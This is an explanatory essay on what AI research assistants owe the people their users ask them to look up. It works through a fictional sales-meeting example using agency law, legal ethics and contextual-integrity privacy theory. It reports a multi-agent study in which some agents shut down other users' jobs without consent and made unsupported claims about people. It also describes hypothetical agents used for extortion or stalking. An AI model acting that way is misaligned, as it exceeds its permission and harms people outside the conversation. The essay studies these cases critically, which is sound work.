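# What AI assistants owe to the people their users ask them to research

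## What happens when an assistant is asked to research someone

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can search the web, open the pages they find and write up the results. People use them to research companies and illnesses, but also other people, such as a landlord, a job applicant or the buyer in a sale. The person being researched usually doesn't know about it. What an assistant owes that person is a fairly new question, and software developers, privacy scholars, professional investigators and data protection lawyers approach it differently.

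Suppose Maya sells scheduling software to hospitals. On Thursday she is meeting Daniel Okafor, who manages purchasing at a hospital two hours' drive away. They have never spoken. The evening before the meeting, she gives her assistant his name and employer and asks for everything it can find, which is an ordinary request.

Maya is the assistant's principal, which means someone whose instructions it acts on. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, use the word this way in setting out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A business that deploys the assistant is a principal too, so if Maya's employer had set it up for the sales team, the employer's instructions would count alongside hers. (Anthropic is also a principal on their account, though it rarely takes part in a conversation.)

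Okafor is a non-principal, meaning that the assistant's work affects him but it doesn't follow his instructions. He is also the researched person, the non-principal the user wants information about. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the wellbeing of non-principals. They give the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Unlike the other side in a negotiation, Okafor can't object or correct a mistake, because he enters the conversation only as text in search results. If he posted a request on his website that AI assistants not profile him, Claude could weigh it but would have no duty to obey it, because under the constitution Claude should treat instructions in search results as information, not commands.

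### From a name to a brief

The assistant first has to settle which Daniel Okafor Maya means. A search on the name alone might return a dentist and a student footballer as well as the purchasing manager, so adding his employer's name helps. If the assistant picks the wrong man, the facts it goes on to collect may be accurate but would be about someone else. Existing products handle this step with varying care. According to Microsoft's *Meeting preparation card*, the documentation for a sales assistant inside Teams, the AI guesses the company from the attendees' email domains when a meeting has no customer record, and picks the best match if there are several domains. Anthropic's *Call Prep*, a set of instructions that Claude follows when preparing for a sales call, lets Claude take names from the text of the invitation or from an email thread when the invitation has no attendee list, but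 requires it to label those people as unverified.

The assistant then starts searching. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training a model for this kind of work on browsing tasks, where it learned to search, click, scroll and combine many websites into a report. A second model graded its answers against known answers or a written rubric. The first model also learned to change direction in response to what it found. That is useful for a question about tax law, but when the question is about a person, the search can move far from its original purpose. A cycling photograph might lead to a club, whose results page gives a town, which narrows down an address. This can happen even if Maya had none of it in mind when she typed her request.

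The user has some controls over the research that Okafor does not. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page for the current version, the assistant may ask clarifying questions and then proposes a research plan that the user can edit. The user can also restrict the search to chosen websites, watch it run, interrupt it, and read an activity history afterwards.

If the assistant follows every lead, it might come back with seven findings:

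1. His job history, from the hospital's staff page. He has worked in purchasing for eleven years, the last four as manager.
2. A talk he gave at a trade conference last spring, about how hospitals compare software bids. The recording is online.
3. A hobby. His social media account is open to anyone, and most of it is about long-distance cycling.
4. A divorce two years ago, from a court's online records.
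5. A post in a patient forum, under a pseudonym, about living with a chronic illness. The writer mentions cycling and a job buying supplies for a hospital, and seems to be Okafor.
6. His home address, from a data broker, which is a company that gathers personal details and sells them.
7. An inference that he is short of money. No page states this. The assistant drew it from the divorce and from the address, which is in a cheaper part of town than his previous one.

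Collection is what the assistant searches for and reads, and disclosure is what it passes on and to whom. The assistant could read the divorce record but leave it out of the brief, the summary it hands to Maya. It would then have collected the record without disclosing it to her, and people disagree about whether this wrongs Okafor at all.

Unlike the other findings, the claims that Okafor wrote the forum post and that he is short of money are inferences, meaning conclusions about a person that no source states. Identifying him as the writer also took aggregation, which means joining facts from separate sources into one account of a person. The staff page doesn't mention cycling and the forum post doesn't mention a name, but together with the social media account they point to Okafor. OpenAI warned in the system card that scattered details which reveal little separately can together give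 "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. Researchers have since measured how well models do this.

The assistant then writes the brief, which people other than Maya may also read. OpenAI's guide *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares sales meetings and saves each brief in the sales team's shared folder. If Maya's company followed the guide, colleagues who have never met Okafor could open the file. The assistant's queries also send information outside the company. Microsoft warns customers that some features of its sales assistant use Bing Search, which takes data outside the organisation's compliance boundary. A query that paired Okafor's name with an illness would disclose the suspicion to a search company before Maya had read the brief.

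Products differ in how long they keep the findings after Thursday. The setup in OpenAI's guide has memory switched on, so the assistant can keep notes, drafts and finished work in a folder that persists between sessions. After 90 days, Microsoft deletes the insights its assistant draws from customer meetings. A ChatGPT deep research report lasts as long as its conversation, but the user can also download it as a Word or PDF file, and deleting the conversation won't delete a copy on Maya's laptop. Storage also makes a weak finding more dangerous, because an assistant summarising its old notes may drop a qualification such as "seems to be his", and a brief written next spring could then report the illness as fact.

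### Meeting research as a product

Companies now sell research of this kind as a routine feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an assistant that could operate its own computer, and the announcement's first sample request was to look at the user's calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings. The company's 2026 guide describes how to automate this work. Every weekday at 4 p.m., the assistant reads the next working day's customer meetings from the calendar, pulls the team's notes on each customer, searches the web for company news from the last 30 days, writes two or three pages, and emails the user a summary.

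Anthropic offers something similar in an add-on to Claude. Its product page, *Sales*, lists call preparation and research on companies and their "key contacts". The add-on works with web search alone if the user has connected nothing else. An Anthropic tutorial shows an account executive using such a brief before a first call. The brief maps the people involved and lists risk signals, and the tutorial leaves the user to decide what to do with the material.

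With some products, Maya wouldn't have to ask. Microsoft's assistant automatically generates insights for all upcoming sales meetings and by default sends a card an hour before each one. The card's detailed view has a section on external attendees, including details added by AI, and suggests icebreaker questions. SuperOffice, which makes customer-management software, emails its users a briefing five to ten minutes before a meeting with the other participants' current role, top skills and education. Chili Piper, another vendor, promises to provide everything that sales representatives "normally Google for".

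These products vary widely in how much they look into each person. *Generate pre-meeting tear sheets from your CRM* (Valodzin, 2026) describes a narrow one, for customers of the software company Carta. Claude builds the brief only from the firm's CRM, the database in which it records its dealings with customers. The brief gives an attendee's title and employer, the number of past interactions and the date of the last one. Okafor would probably expect a supplier to know that much about him. Anthropic's call preparation goes further and calls for a line or two on what each attendee likely cares about, which is a mild inference from their title and earlier contact.

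Humantic AI's main product infers a buyer's personality type from their language and social activity and advises the seller how to approach them. It runs as a browser extension that works on LinkedIn, email and the calendar. The company claims that sound academic research supports the method. Its customers have included the software firm GitLab. According to *Humantic AI*, a page in GitLab's staff handbook, employees who connect their calendar will receive personality insights on every attendee 30 to 60 minutes before a meeting.

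None of these companies advertises divorce records or patient forums, and most of them put the customer's business first and the individual second. Okafor's case is more extreme because Maya asked for everything. But an assistant with open web search can reach court records as easily as company news. The OpenAI brief stays on company news largely because of a sentence in its instructions, and a user can write different instructions.

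The best figures on how common this is come from Salesforce, which has an interest in them because it sells AI agents, assistants that carry out multi-step tasks, to sales teams. Its *State of Sales* (2026) surveyed 4,050 sales professionals in 22 countries in August and September 2025. It reports that 87% of sales organisations used some form of AI and that 54% of sellers had used agents. Sellers expected agents, once fully in place, to cut the time they spend researching prospects by 34%. The usage figures cover forecasting and drafting emails as well as research, so they don't show how many people in Okafor's position end up in a brief, but they do suggest that Maya is not an unusual user.

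### What each side has at stake

Maya wants to be prepared, and there is some evidence that an assistant can help. *Sales agent* (JStrauss, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, reports a survey of 19 of the company's own sales representatives who had used its automatic briefs. They saved an average of 1.7 hours a week on preparation, or about ten minutes for each of the roughly ten customers they typically dealt with. More than 85% said the tool helped them feel highly confident. Nineteen employees rating their employer's product is thin evidence, but a saving of ten minutes per customer is believable. Okafor benefits too, because a seller who has watched his talk on software bids will waste less of his afternoon.

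Like anyone who travels to meet a stranger, she also has an interest in her safety. That interest is modest here because the meeting is at a hospital during working hours, and the staff page is enough to confirm that Okafor works there. It would matter more if she were meeting him alone at a private house.

Okafor's interest in privacy is clearest with his divorce and his illness. The divorce is public because courts keep public records, and the forum post about the illness was written for other patients. Neither was meant for a software vendor. His home address poses a different risk because a stranger could use it to turn up at his door. OpenAI has long trained its models to withhold a private person's address even when it is online.

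Okafor's reputation and his chance of fair treatment depend mostly on the inference about money. His personal finances don't affect what the hospital can pay, but someone reading the brief might still conclude that he would welcome a favour, which is a damaging belief about a purchasing manager who awards contracts. Or Maya might treat him a little differently after reading about the illness, without quite noticing it, and he would have no way of knowing why.

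The illness may not be Okafor's, since many people work in hospital purchasing and some of them cycle. If someone else wrote the forum post, the brief has attributed a disease to him that he doesn't have, citing a genuine post with a working link. OpenAI found in 2025 that its deep research model invented fewer facts than earlier models on PersonQA, a test of questions about people, but that improvement helps less here because the post is real and the error is in whose name is attached to it. Microsoft tells users that its AI-generated content can contain mistakes and that they are responsible for checking it. Maya can check the job history with one click, but to check the forum post she would have to ask Okafor, and she is unlikely to open a sales meeting with that question.

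There are four main answers to what the assistant owes Okafor. The first is that its duty is to Maya, much as an employee's would be, and that it owes Okafor little beyond honesty and a refusal to help her do him serious harm. Contextual integrity, a theory from the philosophy of privacy, holds that information should be shared only as the norms of its original setting allow, so a post written for fellow patients doesn't belong in a sales brief even though anyone can open it. Practitioners of open-source research, which uses only publicly accessible material, hold that the search itself must follow professional rules, whatever ends up in the brief. Data protection law gives Okafor rights of his own over information about him, which he can assert against whoever decides why and how to use it.

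## The view that an assistant's duty is to its user

Suppose Maya asked a human aide, instead of an AI assistant, to find out about Daniel Okafor before Thursday. The aide would read the hospital's staff page, watch Okafor's conference talk and perhaps scroll through his cycling photographs. The aide wouldn't write to Okafor for permission first, and Okafor would probably find such a request strange. On the loyalty view, the same standard should apply to an AI assistant, since it too works for Maya.

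The view starts from what Maya may do herself. The pages the assistant read were public, and she could have read them all in a free weekend. Data protection law can restrict what people do even with public facts. Where it doesn't, it is hard to see why she may do the research herself but not delegate it.

An assistant that polices its user also does its job badly. It has to guess Maya's motives from a one-line request, and she probably has an ordinary reason for asking. If it leaves something out without telling her, she goes into the meeting believing she has seen everything. Suppose the court records held, besides the divorce, a lawsuit in which a former supplier accused Okafor of demanding kickbacks. Maya would need to know that, and an assistant that skipped the court records out of consideration for him would have let her down. She also has to live with the deal, which is a reason to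 let her decide what is relevant to it.

### What agency law asks of a human aide

Agency law governs employees, brokers, lawyers and others who act on behalf of someone else. In the United States the standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute.

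*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the law governing human agents as a baseline for thinking about AI agents. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and obey the principal's lawful instructions. The agent may ignore an order that would expose the agent to prosecution or a lawsuit, and is personally liable for carrying out an unlawful order, whoever gave it.

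That personal liability is the main protection outsiders have. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), a text for law students, agents are always liable for their own torts, which are wrongs such as assault or defamation that a victim can sue over. The principal is also liable if she authorised the act or approved it afterwards. If Maya's aide rang a clinic, pretended to be Okafor's doctor and obtained his records, Okafor might have a claim against the aide, and against Maya too if the call was her idea. If the aide read public pages and wrote an accurate memo, Okafor would probably have no claim against either of them under these rules. The aide owes Okafor only what anyone owes a stranger, even though he is the subject of the research.

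So far the law supports the loyalty view. But its drafters had in mind a person, who can be sued. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and since an AI agent isn't one, it currently has no laws to break. If the assistant falsely wrote that Okafor took bribes, he would have to sue Maya, her employer or the developer. Maya could reply that she never asked for an accusation, and the developer could reply that it had never heard of him.

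O'Keefe and colleagues would fill part of this gap by designing AI agents to refuse illegal acts, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, even when the principal would benefit. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm the principal too much, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In one of their scenarios, an extortion gang's agent sees a 16-year-old boast about his cryptocurrency gains in an online chat group, where he had earlier posted an email address, and starts searching for more about him. The search is much like the one Maya's assistant carries out on Okafor, except that the gang plans to use the results for extortion.

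An assistant that only followed the law would refuse to help that gang. But it could still write Maya's entire brief, including the illness, wherever that was legal, so Okafor's protection would depend on where she happened to live.

Jack Balkin, a law professor, has proposed that the law treat companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those that doctors owe their patients. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that this suits companies whose business depends on pervasive surveillance. They also fear that it would make people complacent about the companies' power and less willing to pursue stronger public regulation.

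Balkin proposes duties to end users, and Okafor is not a user of Maya's assistant. A developer could be an excellent fiduciary to Maya, keeping her search history confidential and never steering her towards a sponsor's product, while its software compiled a file on Okafor. If Khan and Pozen are right that the proposal would draw effort away from public regulation, people in his position would have the most to lose, because they have no relationship with the company that could protect them instead.

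### Whether a role can make it right

A lawful act can still be shabby. Lawyers have argued about this for decades because their job often requires them to act against people who have done nothing wrong. *Philosophical Legal Ethics* (Luban and Wendel, 2017), a history of that argument, describes what scholars call the standard conception of the lawyer's role. On this conception, the lawyer zealously pursues the client's lawful interests, does not judge whether the client's aims are good, and bears no moral blame for helping to achieve them. It allows a partisan to do things for a client that a neutral party may not. If an assistant is Maya's partisan, it may do research for her that a reference librarian would decline to do.

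In 1976, Charles Fried defended lawyers' partiality toward their clients by comparing a lawyer to a friend. He argued that people may favour their friends over strangers as long as they don't violate the strangers' rights, and that a lawyer is a friend for a special purpose. One critic answered that if you adopt a friend's interests as your own, you also become responsible for those interests. The comparison is even weaker for an AI assistant, which may be working for Maya's competitor at the same time.

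A defence based on the client's autonomy applies better to AI assistants. The law is hard for ordinary people to understand, so a lawyer who helps a client do what the law permits helps them exercise a freedom they already have. Public records are also hard to use without help. Wendel himself has developed a political version of this defence, in which people in a free society disagree about morals and settle their conflicts through law, and lawyers who turn clients away on moral grounds replace that settlement with their own views. An AI developer can do this on a far larger scale than any lawyer, because one decision about what its assistant will look up applies to every user.

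Luban doesn't think autonomy settles the matter, and he and Wendel explain why with the case of the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. When the women sued, the company's lawyers questioned them about their sexual practices and hygiene and demanded the names of their sexual partners. The judge allowed it because the answers might have pointed to another cause of infection. Many women dropped their cases. The lawyers could truthfully say they were defending their client's autonomy, but they did it by humiliating injured people. Luban and Wendel argue that the lawyers can't claim the defense of autonomy and disown the humiliation. What Maya's assistant does to Okafor is much milder, but it can also be described in two ways, as preparing Maya for a meeting and as telling a stranger that Okafor may be ill.

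Lawyers also defend partisanship by pointing to the courtroom, where each side has an advocate and the truth is supposed to emerge from the contest. Luban (2009), in *The adversary system excuse*, quotes one who says a lawyer is "a technician" with no responsibility to believe or disbelieve. Luban objects that this excuse is only as good as the adversary system itself. He and Wendel think the system works fairly well for questions of law, which both sides argue in the open, and less well for questions of fact, where an advocate's job includes hiding the client's secrets and casting doubt on true evidence.

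A sales meeting has no judge and nobody to speak for Okafor, so nobody will cross-examine the assistant about its inference that he is short of money. Lawyers also work under professional rules, including rules on how they may research jurors.

An assistant writing a brief is closer to a lawyer giving advice than to one arguing in court. Luban and Wendel say that an adviser owes the client a candid and independent opinion, even when the client would rather not hear it. For Maya's assistant, that would mean telling her that the link between Okafor and the forum post is a guess. Loyalty alone therefore gives Okafor some protection, because a loyal adviser doesn't present weak findings as strong ones, but it doesn't help him if the guess is right.

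In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) disputes the basis of the standard conception. He argues that roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong, and he illustrates this with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people lie to and manipulate each other for their own gain. In Roland, people do the same things on behalf of others, so they think of themselves as virtuous professionals, even though their victims are no better off than those in Badland.

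If Applbaum is right, the comparison with a human aide justifies the assistant in doing only what Maya may do herself. So it matters whether it would be wrong for Maya to work out on her own whether Okafor is the man in the patient forum. Defenders of the loyalty view tend to skip this question, because they assume that if it is legal for her to do this, it is also morally permissible.

A defender might answer that Okafor, as a purchasing manager, knows that sellers look him up. Applbaum warns against treating expectation as consent, since candidates for office expect their opponents to slander them but haven't agreed to it. He does leave room for a fair-play argument that people who willingly benefit from a shared practice may have to accept some of its harsher parts. Buyers and sellers do research each other, and Okafor may well look into Maya's company before Thursday. That practice plausibly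 covers looking up his conference talk, but it is a stretch to extend it to his health.

Applbaum's own test is whether one could give the person who bears the burden a reason he would accept if he were reasonable. Maya could tell Okafor that she watched his talk to learn what he looks for in a bid. She would struggle to give a similar reason for the patient forum. Not everyone accepts this test. Applbaum concedes that if morality is only about adding up benefits and burdens, there is no deep objection to an adversary profession whose benefits equal its burdens. On that view, a useful brief could outweigh a privacy loss that Okafor never hears about.

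### The case for access

The loyalty view is much more convincing when the user has something to fear than in a case like Maya's meeting, where so little is at stake.

A woman about to meet a man from a dating app wants to know whether he gave his real name and whether a court has ever convicted him of violence. Asking for his consent would defeat the purpose, because it would warn a man who had something to hide. A tenant about to pay a deposit wants to know whether the landlord owns the flat and whether former tenants have sued to get their money back. The landlord may already have asked the tenant for references and proof of income.

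A small firm has a less urgent version of the same problem. If Maya works alone, a competitor with a research department will arrive knowing how Okafor's hospital buys software, and Maya won't.

In all these cases the assistant helps the side that knows less. If it refused, a wealthy person could still hire an investigator, and a large company could still give the job to its staff. Refusal would mostly affect people who can't pay for a human researcher. The woman with the date on Friday would lose the assistant's help if its developer, perhaps out of caution, forbade it to look into private individuals.

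Part of this argument is that someone else will do the research anyway. Applbaum lists this among the claims that may be true and still don't justify much. An assistant has no reason to dig up Okafor's divorce for everybody just because an investigator would do it for a rich client. The better part of the argument concerns who gets protection, and it holds even if nobody else would do the research.

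Access to an assistant also helps the other side. The landlord can use the same assistant to look into every applicant, and he deals with more applicants than the tenant does landlords. The man from the dating app can use it to find out where the woman lives. O'Keefe and colleagues mention stalkers who use AI agents to locate a target and find damaging information. Whether easier research helps the weaker party overall depends on which facts the assistant will look for and for whom, so the fairness argument can't support a policy of finding everything for anyone.

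The most important facts in these examples are also fairly specific. The woman needs to know who the man is and whether he has a record of violence. The tenant needs property records and lawsuits over deposits, and neither of them needs posts from a patient forum. Even the small firm mostly needs to know the hospital's budget and current software to catch up with its better-staffed competitor. The argument from access is a strong objection to an assistant refusing to research private people at all, but it gives Maya little claim to know about Okafor's illness.

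### Scale

A human aide can research perhaps a few people in an evening. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to supply skilled work "at low cost and massive scale", and Microsoft's sales assistant already prepares material for every upcoming sales meeting without being asked. The expense of research used to protect Okafor, because nobody would have paid an aide to read years of forum posts before a routine sales call. Once an assistant can do it for almost nothing, he loses that protection, even though the law and the pages haven't changed.

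Defenders of the loyalty view can reply that a thousand harmless briefs are still harmless. If it is fine for one seller to read Okafor's job history, it is fine for fifty, and he may be glad that fifty sellers know his job. The benefits also grow with the number of briefs.

This is right about the job history, which the hospital published for people to read. It is less convincing about his home address, because the difficulty of finding it was much of what kept strangers away. Also, an aide who links Okafor to the wrong forum post misleads one employer, but an assistant that many sellers use could make the same mistake for all of them. If Maya then heard the same thing from several colleagues, she might reasonably take it as confirmation.

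### The aide's conscience

A human aide who came across the forum post might stop reading. The aide might have a sister with the same illness, worry about what Okafor would think if he found out, or tell Maya that this was none of their business. Job descriptions don't mention such reactions, but both employers and strangers have relied on them.

Delegating to a machine may remove this check without anyone deciding to remove it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite work by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan on people who hand unethical tasks to someone else. Such people often state the result they want without ordering any wrongdoing, and avoid looking at how the other party gets it. If harm comes to light, they can blame the other party. Maya's request for "everything" somewhat resembles this, even if she didn't intend it to, because she can truthfully say afterwards that she never asked for medical information.

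One reply is that human conscience was never very reliable. Some aides gossip, and some investigators make a good living by investigating people for divorce cases. Applbaum describes Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI for years, kept his post after the Revolution began, and then executed the king and each defeated faction after him with the same professional detachment. A developer could train an assistant to be more considerate and consistent than many people in such roles.

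That may be true, but it gives up much of the loyalty view. A developer who trains an assistant to consider Okafor's interests has accepted that it should act on more than Maya's wishes. The original comparison was with a decent human aide, who would have scruples about strangers. If assistants should behave like such an aide, they should have some equivalent of those scruples.

### If everyone's assistant does the same

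A brief gives Maya an advantage if her competitors don't have one. If they all do, the advantage disappears, and several strangers now know about Okafor's divorce. He might then close his social media account and ask the conference to take down his talk, which would leave sellers knowing less than before. The users might end up worse off even though each assistant served its own user well.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how groups fare when each person has their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients wanted urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The study compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message each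 other.

A single agent acting for everyone produced better group results than the teams did in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64%. In the joint orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

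Too much loyalty doesn't seem to have been the main cause. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the joint orders, agents often checked out before a message with the request reached them. In reruns of failed Opus 5 runs, 73% kept the request when the experimenters blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with about 46% when they didn't.

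In some of the experiments, pushier agents did better. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often gave an urgent patient a later day because they wouldn't move a routine appointment. New instructions, which included insisting on a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. In the computing budget experiment, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and those runs usually scored higher. The experimenters still considered this behaviour undesirable, since a higher total doesn't help a user whose job was shut down.

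These settings resemble Okafor's case only loosely. The users were competing for limited resources, such as appointments and computing time, whereas Maya doesn't use up a fact about Okafor by reading it. Nearly everyone with a stake also had an agent, but Okafor has none in Maya's search. His closest counterpart is the routine patient who loses an appointment to someone else's agent, and the experimenters counted that run as successful only if the clinic also rebooked the patient. The usual measures of a sales assistant's success would not include what happened to Okafor.

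One finding bears on him more directly. In the joint orders and bookings, the teams' agents often made claims about a person that their information didn't support, which is the same kind of error as announcing that Okafor is short of money. They made such claims in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are rough, because Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unsupported and the experimenters didn't check its verdicts against human judgements. The experimenters also couldn't show that these claims caused the poor results.

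A traffic experiment shows how agents that share a model can make the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the experimenters added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without settling on a single road. Unlike a road, a fact about Okafor doesn't become less useful when many people rely on it, but vendors who use the same assistant could well draw the same wrong conclusion about him.

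The usual reply to this objection is that Maya can't fix the problem by herself. If her assistant holds back and her competitor's doesn't, she may lose the sale, and Okafor's privacy is hardly better protected. That is a fair complaint if the restraint applies only to her, but it is much weaker if the limit applies to her competitors too. A developer whose assistant serves many of them can set such a limit for all its users at once. Some users might then switch to a product without the limit, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI henchmen for much the same reason. But Maya also has something to gain from a common limit, because Okafor may have asked an assistant of his own to find out everything it can about her.

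## The view that context decides what may be collected

Anyone can look up both Okafor's conference talk and his divorce, so a limit on every seller's assistant would need to distinguish them by something other than whether they are public. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell Tech, has worked for more than twenty years on a theory called contextual integrity, which distinguishes such facts by where they came from, where they are going and on what terms.

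In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) discusses shopper cards, closed-circuit television and other ways of watching people who aren't hiding. Older theories of privacy had trouble explaining what was wrong with these. She argues that each social setting has its own norms about personal information, and that both gathering it and passing it on must respect them. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) describes the right to privacy as a right to live in a world where our expectations about the flow of personal information are mostly met, rather than a right to secrecy or even to control.

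Sharing personal information needs no special excuse when it is appropriate to the context. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that building owners expect tenants to disclose details of their finances, and that clients expect lawyers to share their credentials. Neither the tenant nor the lawyer gives up any privacy, because these flows of information are appropriate. But either would be right to feel angry if a good friend told other people about their troubled marriage.

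### Five parameters and a test

Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. Each is described by the role they are playing, such as patient, employer or friend. The information type is the kind of fact, in the terms of its setting, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes. A sender may give it in confidence, sell it, or be legally required to hand it over. The subject may have consented or only received notice. Under reciprocity, each side learns about the other.

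She insists on all five. A rule that health information is private, regardless of who shares it with whom, would stop a patient from describing their symptoms to an ambulance crew.

The 2010 book sets out the test in nine steps, which can be grouped into two stages. In the first, the evaluator describes the new flow of information, identifies the setting and looks for its established norms. A new practice that changes the people involved, the type of information or the transmission principle is a prima facie violation, meaning a breach unless someone can justify it. In the second, the evaluator compares the new flow with the old one, weighing the interests of the people affected, moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. The old norm is presumed to be right, but a new practice can replace it if it does better on these considerations.

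This differs from ordinary balancing because it considers the purposes of the setting. Doctors keep patients' secrets partly to spare them embarrassment and discrimination, but someone could weigh those harms against an employer's wish for healthy staff. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which makes medicine less effective. The same reasoning can also justify disclosing a patient's information. Doctors must report certain diseases to health officials, and she finds this acceptable because it serves the values of healthcare.

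### The seven findings

The table shows how each fact about Okafor normally flows, and what happens to the verdict when it reaches Maya in a sales brief.

| Finding | Subject | Usual sender | Usual recipient | Information type | Usual transmission principle | Verdict for Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job history | Okafor | The hospital | Anyone with business there | Work | Published so that outsiders know whom to approach | No breach |
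| Conference talk | Okafor | Okafor and the organisers | People in the trade, including sellers | Professional opinion | Offered openly | No breach |
| Cycling | Okafor and others in his photographs | Okafor | Friends and other cyclists | Leisure | Shared by choice, open to anyone | Doubtful |
| Divorce | Okafor and his former spouse | The court | The couple, and people checking on the court | Family and legal affairs | Required by law | Breach |
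| Illness | Whoever wrote the post | The same person | Fellow patients | Health | Under a pseudonym, for mutual help | Serious breach |
| Home address | Okafor and anyone who lives with him | Okafor | Friends, neighbours, delivery firms | Whereabouts | Given when they need it | Breach, which the data broker began |
| Shortage of money | Okafor | Okafor, if anyone | His bank or landlord | Personal finances | In confidence, when they need it | Breach |

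The cycling is the hardest detail to judge. Okafor left his account public and might be pleased if a visitor asked about a long ride. But an assistant that reads the account back to the first post is doing something different from friends who glance at his photographs. One line about cycling in the brief seems to be within the norm, but a list of his rides by date and place doesn't.

The other breaches might still be justified at the second stage. Courts open their files largely so that the public can see how courts treat people. Telling a software seller about Okafor's divorce neither serves that purpose nor helps two businesses agree on a price. Telling the seller about a supplier's lawsuit accusing him of demanding kickbacks could be justified, even if the record were in the same database, because honest dealing is one of the purposes of a market.

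Nissenbaum's argument about doctors also applies to the patient forum. People post there because other patients can help them, and they will post less, or less truthfully, if sellers' assistants work out who they are. The guess about money is objectionable less because of Okafor's feelings than because it could tempt Maya to offer him a favour, which would deny the hospital a fair choice between bids.

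### If Maya were someone else

Suppose Maya is Okafor's doctor and everything else stays the same. Collecting his address is no longer a problem, since her clinic has it on file. Collecting news of his illness changes from a clear breach to an arguable one. Doctors usually receive such news, but they usually hear it from the patient, and he hasn't told her. She could argue that the post will help her treat him. But a patient who discovers that his doctor looks for him on forums may stop being frank with her too.

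If she runs the hospital where Okafor works, his job history and address are already in her files. Collecting information about the illness becomes harder to justify, because an employer can act on it. Using the cycling account, which was doubtful for a seller, becomes a breach if she wants to check whether he went riding on a day he called in sick. The guess about his finances looks a little more legitimate, since he awards contracts and a hospital might reasonably require purchasing staff to declare their debts. But under such a rule, Okafor would knowingly supply the facts himself.

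If she is his former spouse, learning about the divorce is no longer a breach, because it was her divorce too. Sharing the address may now be dangerous. Even the staff page, the most innocent of the seven findings, would show someone he was trying to avoid where to find him on a weekday.

Whether it is acceptable for someone to learn a fact can depend on how they learn it. If Okafor mentions his illness to Maya, the seller, over coffee, nothing is wrong, because he chose to tell her. He could still object if she then typed it into her company's shared folder.

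All this makes the theory awkward to apply in a chat. The user gives the assistant a person's name, their employer and a request to find everything about them. The assistant may not know whether the user is a seller, a doctor or a former spouse unless it asks, and a former spouse has a reason to lie.

### Facts about more than one person

Information about Okafor's divorce also exposes the other spouse, who has no meeting with Maya and no connection with hospital software. Researchers call this interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) extends the description of an information flow to cover such cases. It distinguishes a primary subject from secondary subjects, whom the same data expose and who may not know that anyone is sharing the data.

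They distinguish four ways this happens. Several people may own the data jointly, as with a group photograph. People who associate tend to be alike, so facts about one are evidence about another. Relatives share genes, so one person's genetic data is also evidence about the others. A record of where one person was can show where a companion was. For instance, Maya's assistant can learn from a dated photograph of a club ride what half a dozen strangers did that Sunday. If the illness mentioned on the forum runs in families, the post is also evidence about Okafor's brothers and sisters.

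Consent, the usual remedy for privacy problems, falls short here. Okafor could tell Maya that he doesn't mind her knowing about the divorce, but he can't consent for his former spouse or for anyone who lives at his address. An assistant that treats the task as research on one man will easily miss these people, since their names come up only in passing.

### Why "it was public" does not settle the matter

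The loyalty view depends largely on the claim that Maya could have read every page herself. Nissenbaum accepts that people may see things in public, but she says that "public" does not mean "up for grabs", so seeing something does not entitle anyone to do whatever they like with it.

She compares the parameters before and after a change. If ten other shoppers glance at your trolley on ten different days, each learns a little and forgets it. If one company records all ten trolleys, the information type is the same but the recipient is different. A street camera captures no more than a passer-by could see, but it removes reciprocity, because you can't look back at the person watching as you could at a passer-by. Court records changed in a similar way when they moved online, since someone curious about Okafor's divorce once had to go to the courthouse and ask for the file.

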